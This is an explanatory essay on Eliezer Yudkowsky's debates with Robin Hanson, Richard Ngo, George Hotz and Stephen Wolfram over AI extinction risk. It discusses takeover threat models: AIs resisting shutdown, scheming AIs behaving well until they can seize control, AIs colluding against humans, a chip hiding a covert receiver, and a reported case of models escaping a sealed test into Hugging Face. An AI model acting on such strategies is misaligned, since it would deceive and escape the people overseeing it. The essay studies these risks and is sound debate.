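# Eliezer Yudkowsky's debates with George Hotz, Stephen Wolfram and other critics

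## Yudkowsky's argument and the debates about it

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI theorist who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He concludes that if anyone uses anything like present methods to build an AI far more capable than people, everyone on Earth will die, and that governments should therefore halt such attempts worldwide. But in 2006 his institute, then called the Singularity Institute, was asking donors to fund its own self-improving AI, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of his early predictions. Since 2008 he has debated economists, programmers, physicists and other AI researchers, first in blog posts and chat logs and later in recorded debates.

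In these debates, superintelligence means an AI that substantially surpasses humans at every cognitive task, including science, strategy and persuasion. The program Stockfish beats every human at chess but is not a superintelligence, because it can do nothing else. Alignment means making an AI pursue what its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. A chatbot that gives the approved answers on an ethics test may still be unaligned, because it can predict which answers its developers like without sharing their values.

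### The four premises

MIRI's *The Problem* sets out the argument step by step. The institute published it on its own site in February 2025 and that August on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded. According to a note on the forum version, MIRI wrote it independently of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published that September. But Yudkowsky defended the text in the comments, and it follows the case he has made for years. The argument rests on four claims. A critic who refutes any one of them defeats the conclusion that extinction is the expected outcome, but not necessarily the conclusion that AI is dangerous.

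MIRI first claims that AI capability does not stop at the human level. In about a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed all human players after three days without seeing any human games. Hardware also supports the claim, since transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Engineers can give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, while the width of the birth canal limited how far evolution could enlarge the human brain.

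People who think of intelligence as a bundle of separate skills reject this step. The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, objects that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies by pointing to AI's progress since 2022. That year, Pinker doubted that larger language models would overcome blunders such as failing to count three trophies on a table. GPT-4 overcame them, and by October 2026 an OpenAI model had solved Navier–Stokes, a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow. These results rule out a ceiling on AI's abilities near the 2022 level. They don't answer Pinker's point about experiment, and MIRI partly agrees with him that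 a civilization that thinks ten thousand times faster than ours could not develop technology ten thousand times faster, because tests take time.

Some readers accept that AI will surpass humans and dispute only the pace. MIRI wrote in *The Problem* that once an AI can do a task at all, it very soon vastly outperforms any human at it. In the comments, one reader replied that this had not been true so far of chess, mathematics, essay writing or code, and a defender of the text conceded that the passage was hyperbolic. The pace matters because if AIs stay near human level for some years, people can study them and use them for safety work. One commenter estimated that a three-year window like this would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

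The next claim is that a superintelligence will pursue goals. MIRI means only that the AI will keep changing the world in ways that bring about a particular long-term outcome, whether or not it feels anything. The chess engine Stockfish does this within a game. It keeps trying to win whatever its opponent does, and when a plan fails it finds another. MIRI argues that any system able to finish long projects in a world full of surprises must work in much the same way, and that AI companies are training systems to do this because it is useful. The argument then relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that most final goals give an agent reason to seek resources, preserve itself and remove obstacles. An AI whose only goal is to move a ball up a hill has reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't move the ball once it is off.

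Critics of this step doubt that competence gives a system goals. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2021 that a system could understand the world better than people do and still have little tendency to act on that understanding. In 2024, the physicist Stephen Wolfram pressed Yudkowsky on what it means for a machine to have a goal at all.

If an AI does have goals, its intelligence alone will not make them good, because the orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. A brilliant AI might aim only to make as many paperclips as possible. MIRI's third claim is that current training will not make an AI's goals good either. Engineers run a procedure that adjusts a network until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals directly, and many different inner goals can produce the same good behaviour. MIRI cites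 evolution as a precedent. It selected human ancestors only for passing on their genes, but produced creatures who like sugar and fat, tastes that tracked good nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI also compares training an AI to training a tiger. A keeper who trains a tiger not to eat him teaches it to link certain acts with the whip, but does not make it care whether he survives.

MIRI adds that testing cannot close the gap, because an AI with no chance of taking over is in a different situation from one that has a chance, and a scheming AI would behave well until the chance came. In the comments, Yudkowsky compared this to raising a dragon in a city. The owners can train the baby for as long as they like, but they must still be right the first time about the adult, which can burn the city down. He argued that this would remain true if the dragon grew up more slowly, or if there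 were a hundred dragons with a hundred owners.

Many alignment researchers accept that such a moment will come but reject what Yudkowsky concludes from it. One commenter replied to the dragon story that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A change of circumstances is a reason to expect failure only if it affects the mechanism, the commenter argued, and Yudkowsky had not shown that it does. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has complained that Yudkowsky moves from "we must get this right on the first critical try" to the much stronger "earlier failures can teach us nothing". Yudkowsky answered with an example in which two dozen things change between the safe situation and the dangerous one. Careful people observe twelve of them early and foresee six more, which leaves six they miss. He made the numbers up, so the example shows how the plan could fail but not how likely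 that is. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes avoiding the leap by having each generation of AI align a slightly more capable successor, so that nobody ever has to align a mind vastly beyond their own. MIRI considers it unsound from the start to use unaligned AIs for such work.

The last claim is that wrong goals at this level are lethal. MIRI asks readers to picture, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people, and so do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI argues that such an AI could kill people without hating them, because it would have other uses for the land, sunlight and matter they live on, and a reason to stop them from building a rival. The waste heat from its industry alone could make the planet uninhabitable. Critics who expect trade or rivalry to protect people disagree. Some cite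 comparative advantage, the economic principle that even a party better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that people did not keep trading with horses once they had cars. In 2023, the programmer George Hotz questioned whether AIs would cooperate with one another at all.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90 percent unless there is an aggressive policy response soon. People can accept much of the argument without accepting that figure. Pinker (2026) points out in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander, who co-wrote a well-known scenario in which AI exterminates humanity, has put the chance between one in five and one in three.

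### Foom: Robin Hanson, 2008 and 2011

The oldest of these disputes is about speed. In 2008 Yudkowsky shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and the two argued there for months. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Both men thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would matter more than almost anything before it. They disagreed about the likelihood of "foom", a very fast rise in AI capability driven by AI improving AI. In Hanson's description of the idea, a cheap program in a basement becomes able to take over the world over a weekend. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful below 1 percent, while Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

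Yudkowsky's argument rested on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself or builds better successors, and each gain speeds up the search for the next. Writing and science had made people better at discovering things, but nobody could rewrite the human brain. Kaj Sotala, who summarized the debate for the book, compared the process to a bond. If an investor spends the interest every year, the total collected grows linearly, as y = m·t. Reinvesting the interest gives dy/dt = m·y, which has the exponential solution y = e^(m·t). Yudkowsky did not think any such equation could forecast an AI's growth. He drew the looser conclusion that a self-improving AI should either stall or improve explosively, because only a narrow range of diminishing returns would keep its progress slow enough for people to follow. Eurisko, a program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules,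 had already stalled when it ran out of useful changes.

Hanson asked why nothing of the kind had happened before. He imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools improve its tools until it dominates the economy, and observed that the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come close to trying it. Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it displaced nobody and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. He said world growth had jumped only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and that the gains had spread more evenly each time. He too expected machine intelligence to bring fast growth, but across a whole economy of AIs and their owners.

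Hanson and Yudkowsky could not agree on method. Hanson wanted to reason with concepts that economists had already tested on other cases. Yudkowsky answered that all those models assume unmodified human brains, and that AI would change this. He later complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side picks a favourite historical comparison and sticks to it.

Events since have not clearly favoured either man. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* checks their side predictions some fifteen years on and puts Hanson slightly ahead. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, a hand-entered database of facts that Hanson found promising, was a dead end, and that AI would come before digital copies of human brains. Hanson was right that AI designs would converge and that one project's improvements would help others, and he came closer on how much computing power would matter. Yudkowsky sees the record differently,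 and told Ngo in 2021 that GPT-3, a fairly simple design that handled many kinds of task, was even further from Hanson's view than his own forecast had been. Both assessments cover developments before self-improving AI, so neither tests foom itself.

Yudkowsky and Hanson met in person in June 2011 for a ninety-minute debate at a private event of Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky defended the motion that, compared with the farming and industrial revolutions, the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their world. Before the debate, 45 people in the audience sided with Yudkowsky and 40 with Hanson; afterwards, 32 sided with Yudkowsky and 33 with Hanson. The moderator remarked that many more people were now undecided, and Hanson told them they should be. Hanson had won by the rules, though he wrote that this probably said little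 about him, since contrarians usually win such debates. A listener commenting on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky Jun 2011* pointed out a bigger problem, that the margin had moved by six votes while the two sides together had lost twenty.

### Alignment difficulty: Richard Ngo and others, 2021

By 2021 the argument had moved from speed towards the difficulty of alignment. MIRI invited researchers from other groups to a series of written chats and published the logs almost unedited. Soares moderated the chats with Ngo. Ngo agreed that aligning an arbitrarily capable AI looked very hard, but he was more hopeful than Yudkowsky because he expected AIs to do most of the alignment work before they became capable enough to take over.

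Yudkowsky replied that even in a good case, the first groups to build such AI would have between three months and two years before somebody else destroyed the world with it. They would have to use their AI to stop everyone else, which he called a pivotal act. His stand-in example was building nanomachines that melt the world's AI chips. He thought asking an AI to solve alignment was more dangerous than that, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo said this looked like a crux for him, meaning a point on which changing his mind would change his conclusion. If he came to believe that any AI able to help with alignment must already be dangerous, he would lose his reason for hope.

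Ngo and Yudkowsky used mathematics as a test case. Ngo thought an AI trained only to prove theorems could go far beyond human level without having goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky answered that people prove theorems with the same patterns of thought they use to make tools and manage one another, so a training process that finds the patterns for one of these tasks also finds much of what the others need. He said nobody can build a system that is very good at driving red cars but cannot drive blue ones. He allowed that a shallow system might prove a hard theorem by memory and search alone, so the Navier–Stokes solution found by a model supports Ngo's view a little without refuting Yudkowsky's. When Ngo asked what science and taking over the world have in common, Yudkowsky said he had not had much luck explaining it to anyone.

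In the same series, Christiano argued that the basic technology for general AI already existed in systems like GPT-3 and that its impact would grow gradually and predictably with more computing power. Yudkowsky held that nobody yet knew how to build general AI, and that when somebody did, it would come as a surprise and very quickly become able to save or destroy the world.

After 2021 he argued mostly in front of cameras.

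| Date | With | Host, format and length |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Robin Hanson | Overcoming Bias, their shared blog; alternating posts, most of them in November and December |
| June 2011 | Robin Hanson | Jane Street Capital; live debate with a vote, 90 minutes |
| September to November 2021 | Richard Ngo, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, Rohin Shah and others | MIRI; written chats over twelve weeks |
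| July 2023 | Scott Aaronson and Gary Marcus | Coleman Hughes's podcast; video roundtable |
| August 2023 | George Hotz | Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster; live-streamed debate, about 90 minutes |
| November 2024 | Stephen Wolfram | *Machine Learning Street Talk*, a podcast; recorded conversation, about four hours |
| 2026 | Anders Sandberg and other critics | Three exchanges, mainly on how hard alignment is |

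### Debate as a format

In September 2026 Alexander, frustrated by Pinker's posts about AI, challenged him to a public debate with an audience vote and money at stake. Pinker declined six days later, writing that such debates are "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He said they force a complex issue into two sides, reward zingers, bring out the psychology of dominance, and depend on who is in the audience. He thought that if the two of them were going to bet, they should bet on verifiable predictions. Alexander replied on 6 October and agreed that in-person debates are bad for finding the truth. He had wanted one so that he could read Pinker's own words back to him on a stage and make him answer for each sentence.

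The Jane Street vote supports Pinker's view. It recorded a swing of six while twenty votes disappeared, and it doesn't show whether foom is likely. The blog posts of 2008 were slower and far longer, and a reader could still check their predictions fifteen years later. Alexander also has a point, because someone who must answer at once has less room to avoid a question. Ngo and Yudkowsky, typing in real time, reached Ngo's crux after sixteen minutes but had not resolved it when the conversation ended.

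## Whether speed matters and whether AIs would cooperate: George Hotz, 2023

George Hotz became famous for hacking the iPhone and later founded Comma.ai, a self-driving company, and tiny corp, which makes software for running neural networks. On 15 August 2023 he debated Yudkowsky for ninety minutes, live on YouTube and Twitter, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as moderator. Hotz chose most of the topics and Yudkowsky defended his usual position.

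Hotz began by accepting the orthogonality thesis and agreeing that an AI could improve itself to some degree. Earlier that summer, on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for George Hotz*), he had answered yes when Fridman asked whether AI would almost surely kill everyone. He then weakened the claim, saying that people using AI against one another would end society as we know it but not the human species.

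Hotz denied that an AI could improve itself on a server farm until it could kill everyone with diamond nanobots, microscopic machines built atom by atom. He called this an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence. In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), a post on his blog, geohot, he compared designing such machines to breaking AES, a standard cipher. If even a superintelligence can't crack AES, he argued, we should expect other searches to stay hard for it too. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because cryptographers design a cipher so that a nearly correct key gives no hint of the correct one, and nobody designed chemistry that way.

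Both men cited AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Hotz pointed out that it had learned from existing experimental data, not reasoned from first principles. Yudkowsky answered that it had needed no new experiments. He was willing to drop nanobots from the discussion, because mentioning them lost him listeners and his conclusion didn't depend on them. He still expected a real superintelligence to use them.

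### The argument over timing

Hotz had come to argue against foom, especially the claim that it would happen within ten years. Yudkowsky declined to rest his case on it. He asked Hotz how large a gap in capability and speed would doom humanity, and said that a large enough gap would kill everyone however slowly it opened. Hotz took this as a concession and announced several times that they agreed there would be no foom. Yudkowsky kept correcting him, saying that he did disagree about foom but would reach the same conclusion without it.

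Hotz argued that someone who wants to shut AI down has to know when to do it. Yudkowsky replied that nobody will know exactly when superintelligence is about to arrive, and that the endpoint is much easier to predict than the date or the order in which abilities appear. Later Hotz said that time matters because it lets people solve alignment. Yudkowsky laughed and said that he had seen the people working on it and they were not going to solve it. Hotz then said that politicians would reasonably ask whether superintelligence was one, ten or a thousand years away before they did anything.

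Yudkowsky's answer about alignment explains the stall better than anything either man said about foom. If researchers could align AI given another thirty years, then speed is a crux, because it determines whether they get those years. Yudkowsky could set speed aside only because he had already concluded that researchers would not use the time well. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a forum post, sides with Hotz on the importance of timelines but faults him for arguing that because nobody knows the date, it must be decades off.

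The next day, Hotz estimated that all the world's machines had 2 zettaflops of computing power (a zettaflop is 10^21 arithmetic operations a second) and that all its people had 160,000. Machine computing power would have to double about sixteen times to catch up. The world was adding 0.5 zettaflops a year, so he assumed one doubling every four years, which means machines would match people in about 65 years. But he also assumed that production would keep growing in proportion to the total, and in that case the doubling time is closer to three years and the wait is about 50. He concluded that the rise of thinking machines would be as slow and predictable as the rise of "muscle machines", and that it might lead to an economy that doubles every two years, which he thought "sounds awesome".

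These totals don't measure the gap Yudkowsky had in mind. Hotz's estimate works out to 2 × 10^16 operations a second per person, so by his own figures the machines of 2023 had the raw computing power of 100,000 human brains. One AI with good enough software would not need the computing power of eight billion people to outthink any group of them that could work together. When Hotz raised the comparison during the debate, Yudkowsky agreed that humans had far more computing power in total but called the figure misleading, because people combine their thinking poorly.

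### Planets, moons and suns

Hotz thought people combine their intelligence rather well. He argued that a person with a computer is far more capable than a person without one, and that corporations and governments are already superintelligences. Yudkowsky disagreed because an outsider can often point out a corporation's mistakes. Hotz answered that corporations still do things no individual could.

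They used chess as an example of this. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted online on each move. Hotz said the team would have won easily with more practice. Yudkowsky replied that no group of humans, even with unlimited practice, could beat Stockfish 15. Both claims can be true. With practice, a crowd might become stronger than the best individual but remain much weaker than the best program, and Yudkowsky's argument depends only on the gap between the crowd and the program. But chess is a closed game with perfect information, so it doesn't show how large that gap would be in running a war or a laboratory.

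Yudkowsky then compared human minds to planets. He said some AIs are moons that can help them, but others will be suns, and no number of planets and moons outweighs a sun. He added that the suns would work together against humanity. Hotz asked why they would, and why the sides should be humans and machines when humans fight wars against each other.

### How close the brain is to the physical limit

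Before they settled down to that question, they argued about energy. Hotz believes evolution has pushed the brain close to the physical limit of efficiency, which would leave little room for a better thinker running on the same power. The limit in question is Landauer's: erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this comes to

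1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules.

A brain uses about 20 watts, and Hotz said it performs 10^16 operations a second. Each operation therefore uses 2 × 10^-15 joules, roughly 700,000 times the minimum for erasing one bit. That is nearly six orders of magnitude (factors of ten), close to Yudkowsky's estimate of six. A LessWrong commenter started from the same power and number of operations and got four. The commenter didn't show the calculation, but four is correct if each operation erases about 70 bits, which is plausible for arithmetic on long numbers. Hotz claimed that the brain was within one order of magnitude of the minimum. For that to be true, each operation would have to erase around 70,000 bits, or the brain would have to perform vastly more operations than he said.

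Yudkowsky was probably right here, but the point mattered less than the time they spent on it suggests. Landauer's limit sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but does not cap how many bits a machine can process or how fast. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains, so even a machine much less efficient than a brain could do far more thinking than one. Hotz estimated that present chips use 10 to 10,000 times the limit. He also said reversible computing, which saves energy by not erasing bits, may or may not work out.

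### The prisoner's dilemma

In the last half hour Hotz came back to the suns and said that he had found the whole crux. If superintelligences cannot make binding agreements with each other, they will never form a front against humanity. He put the matter as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, where higher is better, it looks like this:

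| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Whatever B does, A scores more by defecting, and the same holds for B. So both defect and get 1 each, though both would prefer 3. Hotz wrote that he was "99% sure" that two complex systems in the real world, with limited time, could not avoid this outcome. Yudkowsky held that superintelligences would have a strong motive to find a way out and would be clever enough to succeed. He said that sufficiently smart agents would fight only if the fight ended in extermination, because otherwise they would foresee the waste and agree to avoid it.

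Yudkowsky had worked on the problem himself. He co-wrote *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), in which the players are programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, since each needs a proof about the other before it cooperates. Let P be the statement "both cooperate", and suppose that P has a proof. Then each program finds the proof and cooperates, so P is true. The formal system in which the programs search can carry out this argument, so it proves "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, a system that can prove this sentence for some P can also prove P. A proof of P therefore exists, and both programs find it and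 cooperate. If the system proves only truths, it cannot prove that a program that always defects will cooperate, so FairBot defects against such a program. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) showed that something similar works for programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length.

Hotz knew of this work and had three objections to it. First, he thought the problem was plainly unsolvable for programs in general. He is right that no program can predict every other program, but two agents who want a deal could make themselves easy to predict. Second, he expected AIs to remain inscrutable matrices of numbers forever, so nobody could prove anything of the kind about them. Yudkowsky expected today's sort of AI to become capable enough to rewrite itself as something else. Third, Hotz wrote that the last thing he would want to do in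 a negotiation is give the other side his source code.

Commenters on *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate*, a listener's summary on LessWrong, discussed the last two objections at length. One proposed that each AI write a small, readable program to negotiate for it. The programs would meet in a closed arena that revealed only their verdict, so the AIs' own code could stay secret and inscrutable. The summary's author asked why anyone would respect the verdict, since an AI could send an honest negotiator that knew nothing of its real plans, collect the concessions, and defect later. The commenter conceded that this was the main difficulty but set it aside as a separate topic.

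Verifying which code another agent is running matters because a proof about some code is useless if the agent is running different code. There are partial remedies. A phone can prove its identity because its maker built in a chip whose secret keys the rest of the phone can't read, and AIs could prove their identity on similar hardware if a third party supplied it. Another commenter described a timing test. Alice sends Carol a program that takes ten seconds on a known chip and at least twenty in any simulation. If Carol returns the right answer in ten and a half seconds, she ran it on the real chip, unless she has secretly built a faster one. So Hotz's 99 percent looks too high, but nobody in the discussion could point to a working system that rivals with something to hide could trust. One commenter recalled that a program that chose at random won a 2013 tournament in which programmers had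 entered FairBot and related programs.

People mostly cooperate without proofs, because they expect to meet again. With the payoffs above, if each player will respond to any betrayal by defecting forever, both do best to cooperate as long as the chance of another round is at least one half. This reasoning would cover many dealings between AIs. It fails when a single betrayal can destroy the other side, because then there is no next round. AIs fighting over a planet might be in that position.

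In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026). Both models came from one company, so the break-in is no evidence that rival AIs could keep a bargain.

### If the AIs did fight each other

Hotz was content with a future in which AIs fight each other forever and humans fight humans. When Patel asked near the end why that would save us, the discussion turned to the familiar suggestions that nature still exists alongside humans and that AIs might like people enough to keep them around. Hotz had given a more definite reason earlier in the debate, which was that people would fight back with AIs of their own, so an AI looking for matter would go for easier targets such as Jupiter. Yudkowsky thought the AI would remove humans first,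 because they could build a rival to it.

Patel also asked what would stop the AIs from coming for the Earth once they had used up the other planets. Hotz said it would all go slowly and was a problem for future generations, and Yudkowsky objected that exponential growth doesn't work like that. According to the LessWrong summary, Hotz put the date about a thousand years away. Its author tried to check this, estimating that humanity uses 1.1 × 10^15 kilograms of material today and that the Moon, Mars, Mercury, Jupiter's moons and the asteroid belt together contain 1.44 × 10^24. With robots that double their equipment every five years, the author got 649 years. But the second figure is about thirty doublings above the first, which would take about 150 years at that rate, or about 60 at the two-year doubling that Hotz welcomed in his own post. One commenter noted that waste heat would slow the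 work down, and another thought Earth's living matter would be an easier place to start than the Moon.

Humans might also survive by playing the AIs off against one another. A commenter on the summary thought it far more likely that the smarter AIs would manipulate the humans. The person who wrote the summary had more faith in AI tools with no lasting memory and no knowledge of the wider situation, such as one that designs a computer chip without knowing what the chip is for. Someone replied that a superintelligence could hide a radio receiver in the chip and take control of the chip later.

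Yudkowsky closed with an analogy to perpetual motion machines. Their inventors add gears until they lose track of the flaw, he said, but the reason the machine can't work is simpler than the machine. Similarly, if no superintelligence wants humans to flourish, no arrangement of superintelligences will produce that result. The analogy goes too far, since a market feeds people whose dinners no farmer particularly cares about. But a market does this for people who have something to offer in return, and MIRI argues that humans eventually would not. Even if Hotz had won the point about the prisoner's dilemma, he would have shown only that superintelligences wouldn't ally with each other. In Yudkowsky's view, a single superintelligence would be enough to wipe out humanity.

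### Hotz's timing after three years

Listeners gave different accounts of when Hotz expected AI to surpass people at every task. One said he thought it might happen within ten years but wouldn't be surprised if it took fifty, while the LessWrong summary gives his range as 15 to 50 years. He was more confident that no AI would gain the power to kill humanity by 2033. That date is still more than six years away, so the forecast remains open.

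The "slow and predictable" claim has held up less well. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This is a mild form of recursive self-improvement, with people still involved, and a doubled pace is far slower than a takeover in a weekend would require. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. The update gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat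 top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

Hotz's estimate of decades could still turn out about right if AI's progress on messy real work lags far behind its progress on "well-specified" tasks. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), the podcaster Robert Wiblin counts this gap among the four biggest open questions in forecasting AI.

### How listeners judged it

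Most of the written verdicts on the debate come from LessWrong, where readers lean towards Yudkowsky. One reader, who wrote the most detailed notes there, thought the debate went well for about half its length and badly after that, particularly on cooperation, which Hotz had not had a chance to prepare for. Hotz tended to change the subject after each of Yudkowsky's standard replies, even when he had room to challenge the reply. The same reader thought Yudkowsky had made his argument needlessly hard to believe by insisting that superintelligences would cooperate, since his conclusion didn't require it.

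*Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* found nothing in Hotz's case to change its author's mind, but said Yudkowsky had not argued very skillfully and had probably not persuaded Hotz. A commenter on the LessWrong summary judged both men's central arguments weak. Hotz won some people over, even on LessWrong. One listener came to agree with him and moved their forecast for human-level AI from 1–3 years to nearer 10. Another agreed with Yudkowsky about Landauer's limit but sided with Hotz overall.

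The security writer Daniel Miessler thought Hotz had lost, mainly because his argument was hard to identify. But in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate* (Miessler, 2023) he complained more about the format. He wrote that debates like this one "fail to isolate the disagreements" because each side keeps restating its position and nobody stops to decide whether a point has been settled. He found Yudkowsky's case compelling and frightening, but wished Hotz had objected that dangerous AIs will probably fail a few times before one succeeds. Miessler thought governments would pass new laws within days if, for example, somebody's AI agent hired a swarm of drones to kill an activist in Trafalgar Square. Yudkowsky's dragon analogy is a reply to this, since a baby dragon's failures may teach its owners little about the adult, but Hotz never prompted him to make that reply.

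Glasp's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023) lists about 202,000 YouTube views for the recording, so these few writers are a tiny and unusually committed part of its audience.

Hotz was delighted with the prisoner's dilemma, which he called an empirical point of disagreement. He has not changed his mind since. In June 2026 he published a post called *The Doom Justifies the Valuation*. Readers who discussed it on frontpage, a site that mirrors the forum Hacker News, took him to be arguing that fear of AI drives up the price of AI companies. Several agreed with him and accused the companies of seeking regulation that would shut out their competitors. One asked why a company would call its own product dangerous if it wasn't, when export controls on Anthropic's Mythos model were plainly bad for profits.

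## What it means for an AI to have goals: Stephen Wolfram, 2024

Hotz assumed that an AI could have goals and argued about what would follow, but Stephen Wolfram first wanted to know what it means to say that a machine has a goal. Wolfram, who founded the software company Wolfram Research and created Mathematica, has spent four decades studying how simple rules produce complicated behaviour. On 11 November 2024 the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) published his conversation with Yudkowsky, which lasts four hours and nineteen minutes.

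The chapter list in MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024) shows how they spent the time:

| Starts at | Length | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 33 min | What AI can do, computational irreducibility, machines succeeding humans |
| 0:33 | 21 min | Ethics, consciousness, copying a brain into a computer |
| 0:54 | 27 min | Persuasion, mathematical truth, quantum mechanics |
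| 1:21 | 23 min | How an AI might perceive physics, whether it has motives |
| 1:44 | 66 min | Explaining behaviour by purpose or by mechanism, how machine learning works |
| 2:50 | 29 min | Goals, optimization and human extinction |
| 3:19 | 53 min | Unintended goals that arise in training, and how dangerous they are |
| 4:13 | 6 min | Economics and the spread of AI |

Going by the chapter titles, Yudkowsky and Wolfram discussed extinction for about seven minutes in the first hour and did not return to it for more than two hours, although it was the subject Yudkowsky had come to discuss. When MIRI (2025) announced the conversation, it noted that he objects even to the phrase "AI risk", because nobody would speak of "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth.

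### Rule 30 and the limits of prediction

Wolfram kept returning to computational irreducibility, his term for processes whose outcome nobody can find without running every step. His favourite example is rule 30, which acts on a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. A cell's next value depends on itself and its two neighbours:

next = left XOR (centre OR right)

OR gives 1 if at least one input is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. A single 1 in an endless row of 0s grows like this:

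```
   1
  111
 11001
1101111
```

For instance, the middle cell of the third row is 0 because all three cells above it are 1, and 1 XOR 1 is 0. After a few dozen rows the pattern looks random. Wolfram has offered prizes for proofs of some of its properties, including that the middle column holds equal numbers of 0s and 1s in the long run. In his *Business Innovation Managing Life QA May 13 2026 Transcript* (2026), he said he had never managed to prove much about the pattern.

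He thinks much the same holds for AI. Engineers can know every number in a neural network and still have to run it to find out what it will do. Irreducibility also makes training harder, because a trainer has to know how a small adjustment will change the result, and in an irreducible system nobody does. "What computes more is harder to train," he said in his *Future of Science Technology QA October 31 2025 Transcript* (2025). When the podcaster Joe Walker suggested that irreducibility makes a mathematical definition of alignment impossible, Wolfram agreed, according to *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, but the reason he gave has little to do with irreducibility. He said that if you ask for AIs that behave like people, somebody will object that people have all kinds of problems.

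Much about an irreducible system can still be predicted. If the row with the single 1 is row zero, then row one million of rule 30 has exactly 2,000,001 cells from its first 1 to its last, and it begins with two 1s. We can know this without running the rule because everything outside the pattern is 0. The new cell on the left edge is therefore always 0 XOR (0 OR 1), which is 1. The cell beside it is 0 XOR (1 OR something), which is also 1, and the new cell on the right edge is 1 XOR (0 OR 0), which is 1 too. Wolfram accepts that such shortcuts exist, and told Walker in *Stephen Wolfram — Constructing the Computational Paradigm* that there are infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", where people can jump ahead to the answer.

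Whether irreducibility counts against Yudkowsky therefore depends on whether "the AI kills everyone" is more like the middle of the pattern or its edge. Chess suggests it is more like the edge, because anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat them, even though predicting its exact moves would require playing as well as it does.

If Wolfram is right that an AI's behaviour is hard to foresee, people should also be less confident in any assurance that it is safe. He has been working on a theory of bugs to explain how a program can pass a thousand tests and fail the next one. In May 2026 he said that the program's behaviour may be like a mountain range, where the slopes give some warning of trouble, or like a golf course, which is flat everywhere except for one hole. People would learn little from safety tests on an AI of the golf-course kind. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about testing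 with his dragon analogy.

Wolfram's argument is stronger when he applies irreducibility to the AI's own powers, because an AI can't skip the steps either. In his *Future of Science Technology QA LIVESTREAM May 19 2026 Transcript* (2026) he gave the example of a drug that binds to exactly the right target and then builds up in the liver and poisons the patient. He calls medicine "footnotes all the way down" and doubts that machine learning can predict them all. Pinker made the same objection about experiments, and irreducibility gives it a theoretical basis. Irreducibility should slow down an AI trying to build something new, but it slows human scientists too, and Yudkowsky's argument requires only that the AI be much better than they are.

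### Whether a machine can want something

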